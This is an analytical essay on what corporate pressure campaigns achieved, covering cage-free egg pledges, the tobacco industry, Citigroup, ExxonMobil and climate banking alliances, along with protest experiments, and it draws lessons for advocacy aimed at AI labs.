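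On another page, *Tell Corporate Execs*, The Humane League invites the public to message decision-makers at six companies that it accuses of abandoning their pledges. The page names the companies but not the executives. Other follow-up happens in private, and campaigners may agree to take down their public criticism once a company starts reporting. That gives the company a reason to settle but makes it harder for outsiders to learn which campaigns worked.

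Unilever was among the first large companies to make a cage-free pledge, and the Open Wing Alliance praised it in August 2025. But by November 2026 it had said it would end its goal of using only cage-free eggs worldwide, according to a campaigners' press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026). Unilever had reached 100% in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7%, from 2023.

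The same release covers nine other international companies that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025, none of which had confirmed doing so in Asia. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and Sodexo has extended its timeline to as late as 2035 in some countries. The hotel group IHG reports that none of its hotels in Greater China meet its commitment, compared with 99.2% in America, though the American figure includes hotels that serve no eggs. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) finds that most businesses that promised to switch to cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not done so.

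### Where laws did some of the work

Many of the places where companies kept their pledges already had laws pushing them to do so. The European Union banned the most restrictive cages in 2012. Ten American states have banned such cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and California's rules took effect in January 2015, months before McDonald's made its pledge. A national grocer would have had to change its Californian supply with or without a campaign. *Hotels, Eggs, and the Corporate Capture of Animal Advocacy* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) dismisses the pledges as theater for this reason. HERBIVORE CLUB is a hostile newsletter, but the hotel-industry report it summarizes also found that regulation and local supply mattered more than guests' preferences.

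Cage-free pledges seem to have some effect beyond that of legislation. Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years in which each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free, after controlling for legislation. If the effects add up, 100 pledges would raise the share by 3.5 points. But companies may be more willing to make pledges in countries where farms are already switching, which would make the pledges look more effective than they are.

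Campaigns and laws also helped each other. Animal advocates had promoted California's ballot measure, and the egg farms that adapted to it could then supply companies elsewhere. In Indonesia, complaints from American groups led to the pressure that raised the minimum wage, and activists then got exporters to pay it. Egorov and Harstad's warning that voluntary promises can delay regulation is still reasonable, but in these two cases laws helped the campaigns.

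### Specific demands and outside checks

A second set of pledges, on chickens raised for meat, helps show why the details of a demand matter. Companies that sign the Better Chicken Commitment promise more space, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside checks. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies with those pledges had reported no progress. Faunalytics puts the extra cost of production at 6 to 22% for these chickens and at least 8 to 19% for cage-free eggs, so cost does not obviously explain why the egg pledges went better. But a company can switch to cage-free eggs in one step, while the chicken commitment requires several changes from farmers who may not have other buyers for a more expensive bird. The egg campaigns also started earlier.

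Deadlines made it easy to see which companies had broken their pledges, but did not ensure that companies complied. Many companies set their egg deadlines under campaign pressure or copied a common date, without a realistic plan for supply. When over 1,000 pledges came due in the same year, there were not enough cage-free hens for every company to keep its pledge, and any company that failed could point to the others that had failed too.

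Outside verification helped most when someone could act on the results. Nike knew a lot about its suppliers but still bought from factories that were not improving. The Accord published what its engineers found and gave unions a way to make brands respond. Cage-free campaigners cannot sue over a missed pledge. They can start another campaign, but that is a weaker penalty and lasts only as long as their money and attention do.

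None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single feature, because the promises also differed in cost, country and industry. The safest inference for AI is that campaigners should prefer a demand that outsiders can check and that a regulator or contract partner can enforce, such as independent testing before each release. They will also need a much shorter deadline, because an AI lab can replace its models many times in the 6.57 years that leading American restaurants and convenience stores took, on average, to keep their cage-free pledges.

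## Tobacco and fossil fuel campaigns in company records and case histories

Demands that an AI lab stop building more capable models are closer to the campaigns against tobacco and fossil fuels than to the egg campaigns. A grocer can replace caged eggs with other eggs, but a cigarette maker has little left to sell if it gives up cigarettes. Oil companies face much the same problem, and the banks that lend to them face a milder version. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which show what executives wrote privately about their critics.

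### Seven chief executives under oath

On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified together before a House subcommittee. The chairman, Henry Waxman, told them that Congress expected "corporations and their senior executives" to be accountable, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. William Campbell of Philip Morris USA compared nicotine with the caffeine in coffee and mentioned that he smoked. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds accused the "anti-smoking industry" of wanting to bring back prohibition. When Representative Ron Wyden asked each executive whether nicotine was addictive, they all denied it.

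Leaked documents soon contradicted them. In one from 1963, a Brown & Williamson executive wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". The Justice Department investigated the seven for possible perjury, and by the summer of 1996 they had all left their jobs.

The hearing probably hastened some of these departures, but nobody has shown how many. R.J. Reynolds's parent company announced that James Johnston, the last to go, was leaving to spend more time with his family. Donald Johnston, another of the seven, ran American Tobacco. Brown & Williamson's parent bought that company later in 1994, so his job was at risk even without the hearing.

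Prosecutors never charged any of the seven. A perjury conviction would have required proof that a witness did not believe his own answer, and most of them had testified only about their beliefs. News on 6's *Justice sues tobacco companies to recover billions* reports that the department began scaling back the criminal investigation in the spring of 1999 and let several deadlines for charges pass that summer.

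In September 1999, the United States sued the cigarette companies, as the Department of Justice announced in *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999). A judge dismissed the claims for health care costs but allowed a racketeering claim to proceed. In 2006, the court found that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

Replacing the executives did not quickly change what the companies told the public. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* dates Philip Morris's first partial concession to October 1997, when the company told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions" but still insisted that a proper definition should include intoxication. At a House hearing in January 1998, several tobacco chiefs, including Steven Goldstone of RJR Nabisco, acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or that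 smoking caused disease, according to Nautilus. None of the original seven was still a chief executive by then, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998).

But the companies' legal position had changed as well as their leaders. More than 30 states had sued, and Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, had admitted that smoking was addictive as part of a settlement. The other companies wanted Congress to approve a deal that would limit future lawsuits, which gave them a strong incentive to sound more reasonable, whoever was in charge.

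### The chief executive who considered leaving tobacco

Philip Morris's private records are more encouraging for campaigners, at least at first. In 1990, its vice chairman, R.W. Murray, wrote that tobacco could be a dying industry. He recommended spending two years trying to improve the business climate, then getting rid of tobacco if that failed. At a meeting the next year, image consultants compared the company's business to prostitution and drug trafficking.

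Michael Miles became chief executive of Philip Morris in 1991. He had run Kraft, a food company that Philip Morris bought in 1988, and was the parent company's first leader from outside the tobacco industry. By 1994, he and the rest of senior management supported separating the food business from tobacco. The reasons Miles gave were hostile press coverage, lawsuits, and a boycott of the company's food brands by the activist group INFACT.

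Managers took the plan to the board in April 1994, the same month as the hearing, and withdrew it in May on the advice of the company's lawyers. Miles resigned in June. *Philip Morris Chairman Unexpectedly Resigns* (Henriques, 1994) reports that he said in his statement only that it was time for a leader with a background in tobacco. Murray and another longtime tobacco executive, Geoffrey Bible, replaced him, and the company does not seem to have seriously considered getting rid of tobacco again.

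Pressure had therefore helped persuade a chief executive to propose a drastic change that he could not carry out. Any campaign that relies on winning over one person, such as Hassabis or Altman, risks the same outcome. Campbell, who ran the American cigarette subsidiary, testified at the televised hearing rather than Miles, who had the authority to propose a breakup.

The plan was meant to protect the food business from tobacco's reputation and legal risks. Even if it had succeeded, a separate company would have gone on selling Marlboro. Philip Morris, by then renamed Altria, spun off Kraft in 2007 and still sells Marlboro in the United States. An AI company could similarly continue its most criticized research by moving it into a separate firm.

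### Dividing the critics

In 1995, Philip Morris began Project Sunrise, a plan to make smoking and the company socially acceptable again by 2006. Part of the plan, known as Fair Play, aimed to weaken the anti-smoking movement. Joshua Slavitt, who directed policy issues, wrote in a 1996 memo that success had given activists a "sense of invincibility" that might blind them to efforts to divide them. He recommended researching anti-smoking groups, befriending the moderate ones, reducing their funding and damaging their credibility.

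Slavitt thought laws against selling cigarettes to minors were the best way to approach moderates. Philip Morris could advertise the partnership if a health group accepted its help, or question the group's motives if it refused. The company also expected other activists to attack any group that cooperated, which would use up time and money they could have spent on legislation.

Philip Morris's consultants compiled information on anti-smoking groups and their leaders, funding and priorities. In 1998, the national office of 4-H, a youth organization, accepted the company's money for an anti-smoking program, but many state and local clubs refused to take part after health groups objected. Philip Morris's corporate affairs staff concluded that the company should approach local groups first, because critics would find that harder to detect. There is less evidence that the company managed to cut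 its opponents' funding or discredit them. Executives knew from the late 1990s that their papers might become public, so the later files may be incomplete.

In the models and online experiment described earlier, moderate groups gained from the threat of radical ones because companies competed to work with the moderates. Philip Morris saw partnerships with moderate groups as a way to isolate the radicals. If a lab invites an AI safety group to advise it, the group should therefore ask what it would be allowed to publish or veto, since the lab may benefit from the invitation even if it ignores the advice.

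### Asking the public what to change

From 1999, Philip Morris took a new approach, which it called "societal alignment", and tried to find out what the public expected of it. Focus groups in three American metropolitan areas told the company that a responsible cigarette maker would admit what it knew about disease and addiction, discourage young people from smoking, warn the public, settle health care claims and develop less harmful products.

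The company met some of these expectations, mostly where doing so did not threaten cigarette sales. In October 2000, it accepted on its websites the medical consensus that smoking is addictive and causes serious disease, but it did not admit to any earlier deception or change its position in court. When it surveyed seven countries in Europe and the Middle East, more than two-thirds of respondents in each supported larger health warnings and higher taxes to pay for medical care. Its recommendations for four of these countries all included youth smoking prevention, but none included larger warnings or higher taxes.

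McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, found a similar motive in Philip Morris's programs to help people quit smoking. The company's youth smoking department began funding them because of concerns about regulation. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* quotes a confidential description of PM21, a wider program, as an effort "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris". PM21 advertised the company's donations to causes such as the arts and the prevention of domestic abuse.

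These responses were mostly token, but they may have improved public opinion for a while. The share of Americans with a favorable view of Philip Morris rose from 23% in 1999 to 39% in 2000, though the company's publicity was not the only possible cause. But in a 2004 survey, 59% of respondents still thought the responsible thing for cigarette companies to do was to phase out of the business.

AI labs could do the same kind of research. For example, they could ask the public what a responsible lab would do, then adopt every suggestion except a slower schedule.

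### What lawsuits, prices and laws changed

The tobacco companies faced several kinds of pressure at once, so the most direct cause of each change is easier to identify than everything that contributed to it.

| What changed | When | Most direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| Seven chief executives left their jobs | 1994–1996 | Mixed: possibly the hearing and perjury investigation, but also a takeover and ordinary turnover |
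| Philip Morris's managers proposed a breakup, then withdrew it | 1994 | Lawsuits, bad press and a boycott prompted the plan; lawyers stopped it |
| Philip Morris partly conceded that smoking is addictive | 1997 | Legal losses and falling public support |
| Companies paid the states and accepted limits on marketing | 1998 | State lawsuits |
| Philip Morris's websites accepted the medical consensus | 2000 | Concern for its reputation |
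| The Food and Drug Administration gained authority over tobacco | 2009 | An act of Congress, which Philip Morris supported |

The largest change came from the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, in which four tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. They also had to stop using billboards and cartoon characters, close their main lobbying group and publish internal documents. States could take them to court for breaking these terms, which puts the agreement at level 4 on the scale of outcomes.

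The agreement also worked like a tax. The leading companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack when it was signed, and higher prices discourage smoking. But the annual payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so the states gained a financial interest in the industry they were policing. A government that took a share of an AI lab's revenue could gain a similar interest in the lab.

About 25% of American adults smoked in the mid-1990s, and under 12% did in 2022. Over those years, governments raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in many public places, and attitudes toward smoking changed. These changes make it impossible to say how much of the decline came from the embarrassment of seven tobacco executives. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* links falling sales in richer countries to measures such as advertising bans and plain packaging, and reports that global cigarette sales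 volume fell by 20% between 2008 and 2018.

The companies still did not leave the business. *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* (Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek, 2024) examined nine leading tobacco companies from 2008 to 2023. The number of cigarettes they sold fell steadily, but newer products brought in little revenue compared with cigarettes.

### Selling the shares

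Divestment campaigns ask investors such as universities and pension funds to sell their shares in an industry's companies. Someone else buys the shares, so a sale does not take money out of the company directly. The sale's effect depends on whether it lowers the share price or makes the company look like an unacceptable partner.

Philip Morris took the threat of divestment seriously. In UCSF (2004), the nursing researchers Ruth Malone and Nathaniel Wander describe how the company used similar arguments against divestment at Johns Hopkins and Yale. It told public pension funds that their managers had a duty to earn the highest returns. *Keeping Public Institutions Invested in Tobacco* reports that Philip Morris also commissioned a study from the investment advisers Wilshire Associates to restore its credibility with these funds.

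Only seven American states limited their tobacco investments, although campaigners raised the issue in at least 18 others. Philip Morris's low share price made its financial argument against divestment harder to defend, and campaigners could use it to argue that tobacco was a bad investment. But the price seems to have been low mainly because of lawsuits. Stock analysts told the company that their clients paid about 40% less for its shares because of the "litigation time bomb".

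### Reading a case history

The tobacco papers are good evidence about how campaigns affect a company, because they show that criticism reached top executives, which kinds they feared, and how they planned to respond. But the staff who wrote the papers had their own motives. A manager whose job was to fight activists could win a larger budget by making them sound dangerous. Some of the plans also never went ahead.

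Case histories also cannot provide a success rate because, like the newspaper counts of boycotts, they leave out many failures. Writers tend to choose dramatic cases. The tobacco archive exists because the industry lost in court, and companies that defeated their critics had less reason to open their files.

The fossil fuel cases that follow have far fewer internal papers, so the evidence comes more from the timing of events and the wording of the concessions.

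### Sandy Weill and Citigroup

The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) wrote to Citigroup in April 2000 asking it to stop financing logging, mining and oil projects that damaged forests and the climate. Citigroup agreed to meet, but RAN's executive director, Michael Brune, thought the meetings were only "discussions", according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign: Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (B)* (Baron and Yurday, 2004) quotes the campaign manager, Ilyse Hogue, as saying that after two years nobody who could make decisions seemed to be paying attention.

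In 2002, the Enron scandal and revelations of biased research by Citigroup's stock analysts gave RAN an opening to increase the pressure and target Citigroup's chief executive, Sanford "Sandy" Weill, personally. Activists canvassed his hometown. Weill was close to retiring as chief executive, and RAN believed its campaign could threaten his legacy (Baron and Yurday 2004, *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (C)*).

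Fortune's *The Mosquito In The Tent* (2004) recounts that Citigroup chief executive Sanford Weill opened a newspaper on a family vacation in Europe and found his picture in a full-page advertisement that called him an environmental villain. He later said explaining it to his grandson was no fun. On April 2, 2003, protesters disrupted his talk at Cornell, his old university. On April 11, four days before the annual shareholder meeting, a Citigroup vice president contacted the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) seeking a truce, according to In These Times' *A Green Peace*.

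In January 2004, Citigroup promised not to finance commercial logging in rain forests or projects that harmed indigenous people, and to report the greenhouse gas emissions of the energy projects it financed. The New York Times' *Environmentalists Get Citigroup Pledge* (2004) notes that the rules did not apply to existing deals. In Democracy Now!'s *Rainforest Action Network Declares Victory* (2004), Hogue said that the policy also put some ecological areas off limits to investment. RAN had asked for such "no-go zones" during the negotiations, so this part of the policy reflects the campaign's demands.

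It is harder to tell how much Weill's discomfort mattered. RAN was also running television advertisements in which celebrities cut up their Citi cards, and Hogue said that Citigroup negotiated because it was worried about its brand. The bank had been talking to institutional investors and more moderate environmental groups, and was already helping to draft shared lending standards, the Equator Principles. Personal pressure on Weill may have helped bring about the truce, but Chuck Prince, who replaced him as chief executive before Citigroup announced the policy, had to agree to the terms.

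Weill was an unusually good target because he cared about his legacy and could meet much of the demand at little cost to Citigroup, which had many other lines of business. RAN's campaign against Boise Cascade, a forest products company, was more difficult. Boise urged RAN's major donors to stop giving, and a House subcommittee subpoenaed RAN's records after its opponents challenged its tax exemption. Boise gave in after customers such as Kinko's canceled all or part of their contracts and the chief executive of Lowe's, another customer, called Boise's chief executive. Pressure from the customers RAN had also targeted seems to have mattered more than protest.

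Citigroup's forest policy had some effect. Rainforest Action Network's *Citigroup Commended For Enforcing Environmental Policy* (2005) praised the bank for requiring a timber client in Southeast Asia to get independent certification. After its leaders met Prince, however, Rainforest Action Network (2007) complained that Citi had "dragged its feet long enough" on climate change.

Citigroup's 2004 policy mainly required it to report the emissions of energy projects, so the bank could comply with most of the policy while continuing the lending that RAN had set out to stop. In 2011, RAN accused Citigroup of breaking its promise by raising $34 billion for coal and oil companies in 2010. BankTrack, which monitors bank lending, later cited a campaigners' report that named Citigroup the largest financier of American coal power in 2013.

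### New directors at ExxonMobil

In 2021, a small investment firm called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, proposed its own candidates for the company's board. It argued that Exxon had earned poor returns and was unprepared for a world that used less oil. BlackRock and other large investors supported some of the candidates, and three won seats on the 12-member board. Protesters rarely achieve this, and the "just vote no" campaigns discussed earlier could embarrass directors but not replace them.

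The chief executive, Darren Woods, kept his job. In January 2022, Exxon announced a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal leaves out the emissions from customers burning its fuel, which make up most of the total. In 2023, Exxon agreed to buy the oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. The next year, it sued two investor groups to keep their climate proposal off the shareholder ballot, and continued the case after they withdrew the proposal.

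Exxon did plan to spend more on lower-emission projects, such as capturing carbon dioxide. By late 2024, it expected to invest up to $30 billion in them between 2025 and 2030. In December 2025, it reduced that to about $20 billion, or roughly a tenth of its planned capital spending for the period. The new directors may have encouraged some of this investment, but there is no public record of how they argued or voted.

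Part of the explanation is that investors had chosen the directors to make Exxon more valuable. When oil prices jumped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, producing more oil became the easier way to do that. In 2025, Engine No. 1 itself joined Chevron in a plan to build gas-fired power plants for data centers. A safety-minded director elected by an AI lab's investors could face the same conflict if the lab expected large profits from a new model.

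### Confronting bankers again

Climate Defiance, a group founded in 2023, interrupts public appearances by officials and by oil and bank executives, then posts videos of the confrontations. The tactic can bring a small group a large audience without the years of organizing that RAN put into its Citigroup campaign. But there is no good evidence that these confrontations have changed an oil company's investments or a bank's lending.

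Citi faced a longer campaign in the summer of 2024. A coalition of climate groups repeatedly blockaded its New York headquarters, demanding that it stop financing new fossil fuel projects. Police made hundreds of arrests. Citi did not agree, and on December 31 it left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to reach net-zero emissions from their lending by 2050.

The protests probably did not cause Citi to leave. Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had left earlier that month, and all six of the largest American banks had left by early January. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and officials in several Republican-led states had in effect been running their own campaign, threatening to withhold public business from banks that restricted lending to oil companies. Those threats made it more expensive for banks to concede to climate activists.

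The 2004 campaign had also asked for less, since Citigroup could give up financing for rain forest logging more easily than financing for new oil and gas projects around the world. Activists who cite the victory over Weill as proof that confronting executives works should compare the demands as well as the tactics.

### What happened to the climate pledges

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with United Nations backing and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust rules. Banks in the United States left first, followed by banks in Canada and then elsewhere. In August 2025, the alliance asked its remaining members to vote on replacing membership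 with voluntary guidance (UNEP FI, 2025), and it shut down on October 3.

Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) notes that the alliance's guidance on setting targets remains available. Banks can still follow it, but they can no longer lose their membership for ignoring it.

A similar group for asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left, according to ESG Dive (2025). That October, it stopped asking members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050, as Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports.

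Banks can leave a climate alliance and still keep their own targets. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 goal and its 2030 targets, while the other five major American banks kept their internal targets. The Sierra Club, which campaigns against fossil fuel lending, considers those remaining targets too weak to meet global climate goals.

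Some oil companies went back on more specific plans. BP promised in 2020 to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in 2023, after oil prices had risen, then dropped it in 2025 and increased spending on oil and gas. In 2024, Shell weakened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells and abandoned its 2035 target.

These promises were easiest to keep when oil prices were low and politicians favored climate action, and they did not last once keeping them became expensive. The alliances were also meant to ensure that no bank had to act alone, but acting together exposed the banks to antitrust complaints. AI labs that agree to slow down together could face the same complaints unless a law or regulator permits the agreement.

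### The best case for these campaigns

Campaigners can reasonably reply that they had goals besides persuading executives. In an internal email, John Galletta of Philip Morris called anti-smoking activists "the primary cause of the current regulatory environment". He worked on regulatory affairs and may have exaggerated the threat, but he wasn't writing for the public. If he was right, the movement succeeded by making laws easier to pass, even while the company resisted.

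In Egorov and Harstad's model, voluntary action can forestall regulation, and Philip Morris hoped it would. But the company also had to support some regulation to look responsible, and its loss of social standing made politicians and health groups wary of working with it. The tobacco industry has lost more influence over the laws that govern it than most industries have. An international treaty that took effect in 2005 requires member governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

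The stigma also affected employees. Outside directors remarked on poor morale at Philip Morris USA in 1993, although the business was still very profitable. A year later, Murray called morale his one significant concern about the future of the tobacco business. AI labs compete intensely for researchers, so a campaign that made working at a lab less respectable could hurt the lab more than a fall in sales would. Such a campaign could also drive away the employees who care most about safety.

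RAN's campaign helped make environmental rules normal in finance. Within months, Bank of America announced guidelines that went beyond Citigroup's. By the end of 2020, all six of the largest American banks had ruled out financing oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, and no major oil company bid when the government auctioned drilling rights there in January 2021. Low oil prices and the threat of lawsuits also discouraged bidders. The banks gave up very little existing business by making this promise, which is probably one reason campaigners could get them to make it.

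## Experiments on how the public reacts to confrontation and to company promises

Tobacco executives and bankers worried about what the public thought of them, but case histories cannot show how much a particular protest changed anyone's mind. Experiments can come closer to showing this. Researchers randomly assign people to read about either a peaceful protest or a disruptive one, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference in the answers that is too large to be luck must come from the descriptions.

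### How disruption affects support for the protesters

Protesters once blocked the path of Matthew Feinberg, a social psychologist at the University of Toronto, on the Berkeley campus. He supported their cause but struggled to sympathize with them afterward, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The encounter led to six experiments on how people respond to extreme protest. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) defines extreme protest as behavior that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The participants were Americans recruited online, and Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, reports that there were 3,399 in all. Participants read about protesters who, for example, blocked a highway or vandalized property.

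In all six experiments, participants were less supportive of movements that used more extreme tactics. In five, their support for the movement's central cause also fell. Even people who shared the protesters' politics reacted this way. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* describes how conservatives lost sympathy for anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals lost sympathy for demonstrators who stopped carloads of Donald Trump's supporters from reaching a campaign event.

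Feinberg and colleagues think people first judge the protest immoral, then feel less emotional connection to the protesters, then identify with them less and therefore support them less. If so, a hunger strike may not provoke the same reaction, since it mainly harms the striker. A blockade of Anthropic's entrance would be much closer to what the participants read about.

Activists seem to expect the opposite. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they believed that these tactics would win popular support.

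A campaign can lose popular support and still succeed. The dilemma in the paper's title is that extreme protest can draw attention and put pressure on institutions while making the public like the movement less. For example, banks and insurers did not need to like the activists to drop Huntingdon Life Sciences.

### Whether radicals help moderates

A group that turns people against itself might still help its allies. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this radical flank effect in two experiments. In one, 1,116 Americans, recruited to include an equal mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents, read about two animal-rights groups. Every participant read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against the cruel treatment of farm animals.

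The description of the other group varied at random in two ways. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and doused streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, with some advocating violence against farmers. The group wanted either better conditions on farms and less meat eating, or an end to the use of animals for food.

The other experiment used the same design with 1,656 people and two climate groups. In the radical version, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

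| Average rating | Other group used peaceful tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal-rights group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

In both experiments, support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. The radicals lost more support than the moderates gained. In the animal-rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the size of the moderates' gain.

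Radical aims reduced support even more. Support for the animal-rights group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals for food, and the radical aim did not measurably increase support for the moderates. If people react similarly to AI groups, a group that demands an end to frontier AI development could become unpopular without making a call for independent testing look more reasonable.

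These results fit the earlier ones because the two papers mostly measured support for different groups. Feinberg and colleagues measured support for the movement whose members had used the extreme tactics. Simpson and colleagues found that such groups lose support too, but they also asked about a separate group that had done nothing extreme. Someone stuck behind a blockade can resent the people blocking the road and think better of a group that only lobbies politicians.

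The papers' findings on support for the cause itself are harder to reconcile. In the radical flank experiments, radical tactics did not reduce support for climate policies or people's willingness to eat less meat. Perhaps participants could support the cause without supporting the tactics because they also read about a peaceful group.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have favored the radical flank effect. Participants read about one group soon after the other, which makes a contrast easy to notice. Outside an experiment, opponents can also try to persuade the public that the two groups are the same. Because everyone read about two groups, the results compare having a radical ally with having a peaceful one, and cannot show whether moderates would be better off with no ally.

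A much larger French experiment found no radical flank effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* used a representative sample of 8,001 people to test reactions to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about the extreme protests were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The drops were larger for more extreme protests. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise.

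If the French participants were split evenly among the four protests and the control group, the experiment had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect as large as 0.14 standard deviations. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the French and American results. But the protests and countries differed, so the American result could still be right for Americans.

### Does the cause suffer?

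Other experiments suggest that people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme protest reduced support for the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action.

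That finding is weaker than it sounds because the study was small and could have missed a small effect. If half of the British participants read about each kind of protest, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations.

In a 2025 survey experiment by Joly, at the Free University of Berlin, people also disliked obstructive climate protests but did not become significantly less supportive of the activists' goals. Some versions of the story they were given included vigilantes intervening against the protesters, but this did not change people's reactions.

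The evidence that extreme protest makes the protesters unpopular is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it damages their cause. The French experiment is the strongest evidence that it might damage the cause, because it was large and measured support for actual policies.

### Protests outside the laboratory

Everyone in an experiment reads about the protest, but in ordinary life most people never hear about a peaceful march, while a blockade may lead the news. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, argues that this difference makes the experiments misleading, because even if a radical protest does less for public support each time somebody sees it, far more people see it than see a peaceful one.

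This argument depends on radical protest still gaining some support, even if it persuades a smaller share of the people who see it. If 1 million people see a march and 2% become supporters, the march gains 20,000 supporters. If 10 million see a blockade and 0.5% become supporters, the blockade gains 50,000. But if the blockade drives away 0.5% of the people who see it, it loses 50,000 supporters, and more coverage increases the loss. Comparing an extreme protest only with a peaceful one cannot distinguish a smaller gain from a loss. The French experiment also compared extreme protests with a control group and found harm, which counts against Ozden's argument, at least for climate protests in France. Coverage can still help in ways that questions about support do not measure, such as by forcing politicians to discuss the subject.

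In *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, Markus Ostarek and coauthors studied a real protest instead. The British group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway that circles London. In nationally representative surveys before and after the protests, the researchers asked 1,415 people about their attitudes to climate policy and to Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased also came to support Friends of the Earth more and identify with it more. The p-values were 0.004 for support and 0.007 for identification, which means that chance alone would rarely produce links this strong, but they don't measure how large the change was.

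The study did not randomly assign these people to hear about Just Stop Oil. COP27, that year's United Nations climate conference, took place at the same time, and the researchers attributed a rise in support for climate policies mainly to news coverage of it. People who noticed Just Stop Oil may have followed climate news more closely, in which case coverage of the conference could have improved their opinion of Friends of the Earth too.

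German polling over a longer period suggests the opposite. Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades* reports that support for the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023, as radical activists began blocking streets. The survey was by More in Common Germany, which studies social cohesion. Energy prices also soared over the same period after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the blockades may explain only part of the fall. Still, support fell for the movement as a whole, so it isn't safe to assume that moderates automatically benefit from radicals.

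Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal-rights protests could worsen attitudes toward animals in the short term, but cites newer research suggesting that this backlash fades. If hostility to radicals fades, any benefit to moderates may fade too. A lab that expects either reaction to be brief has a reason to wait before making decisions.

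### How voluntary promises affect support for a law

Public opinion also matters after a company responds. A campaign that wins a voluntary promise may find that fewer people now want a law.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voluntary programs in which companies limit their own environmental harm reduce demand for government regulation. The participants were voters, activists and government officials. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation. The effects were strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

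The results for activists and officials are especially useful because executives and legislators hear from these people directly. The results also mean that a campaign group that has just won a promise from a lab may itself lose interest in a stronger law.

A campaign can therefore end up worse off by accepting a concession that does some good. Suppose a law would reduce a risk by 50% and has a 30% chance of passing, while a voluntary policy would reduce the risk by 5%. Without the policy, the expected reduction is 15%. With the policy, if the law would replace it, the expected reduction exceeds 15% only if the law's chance of passing stays above about 22%. If the policy is a token response that does nothing to reduce the risk, any fall in the law's chances lowers the expected reduction.

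Promises from a whole industry seem to reduce demand for a law the most. This is a problem for AI campaigners, who have good reason to ask every lab to sign the same commitment, so that none has to slow down alone. Campaigners could protect that demand by treating the commitment as a draft of the law they want and by continuing to ask for legislation on the day the labs sign.

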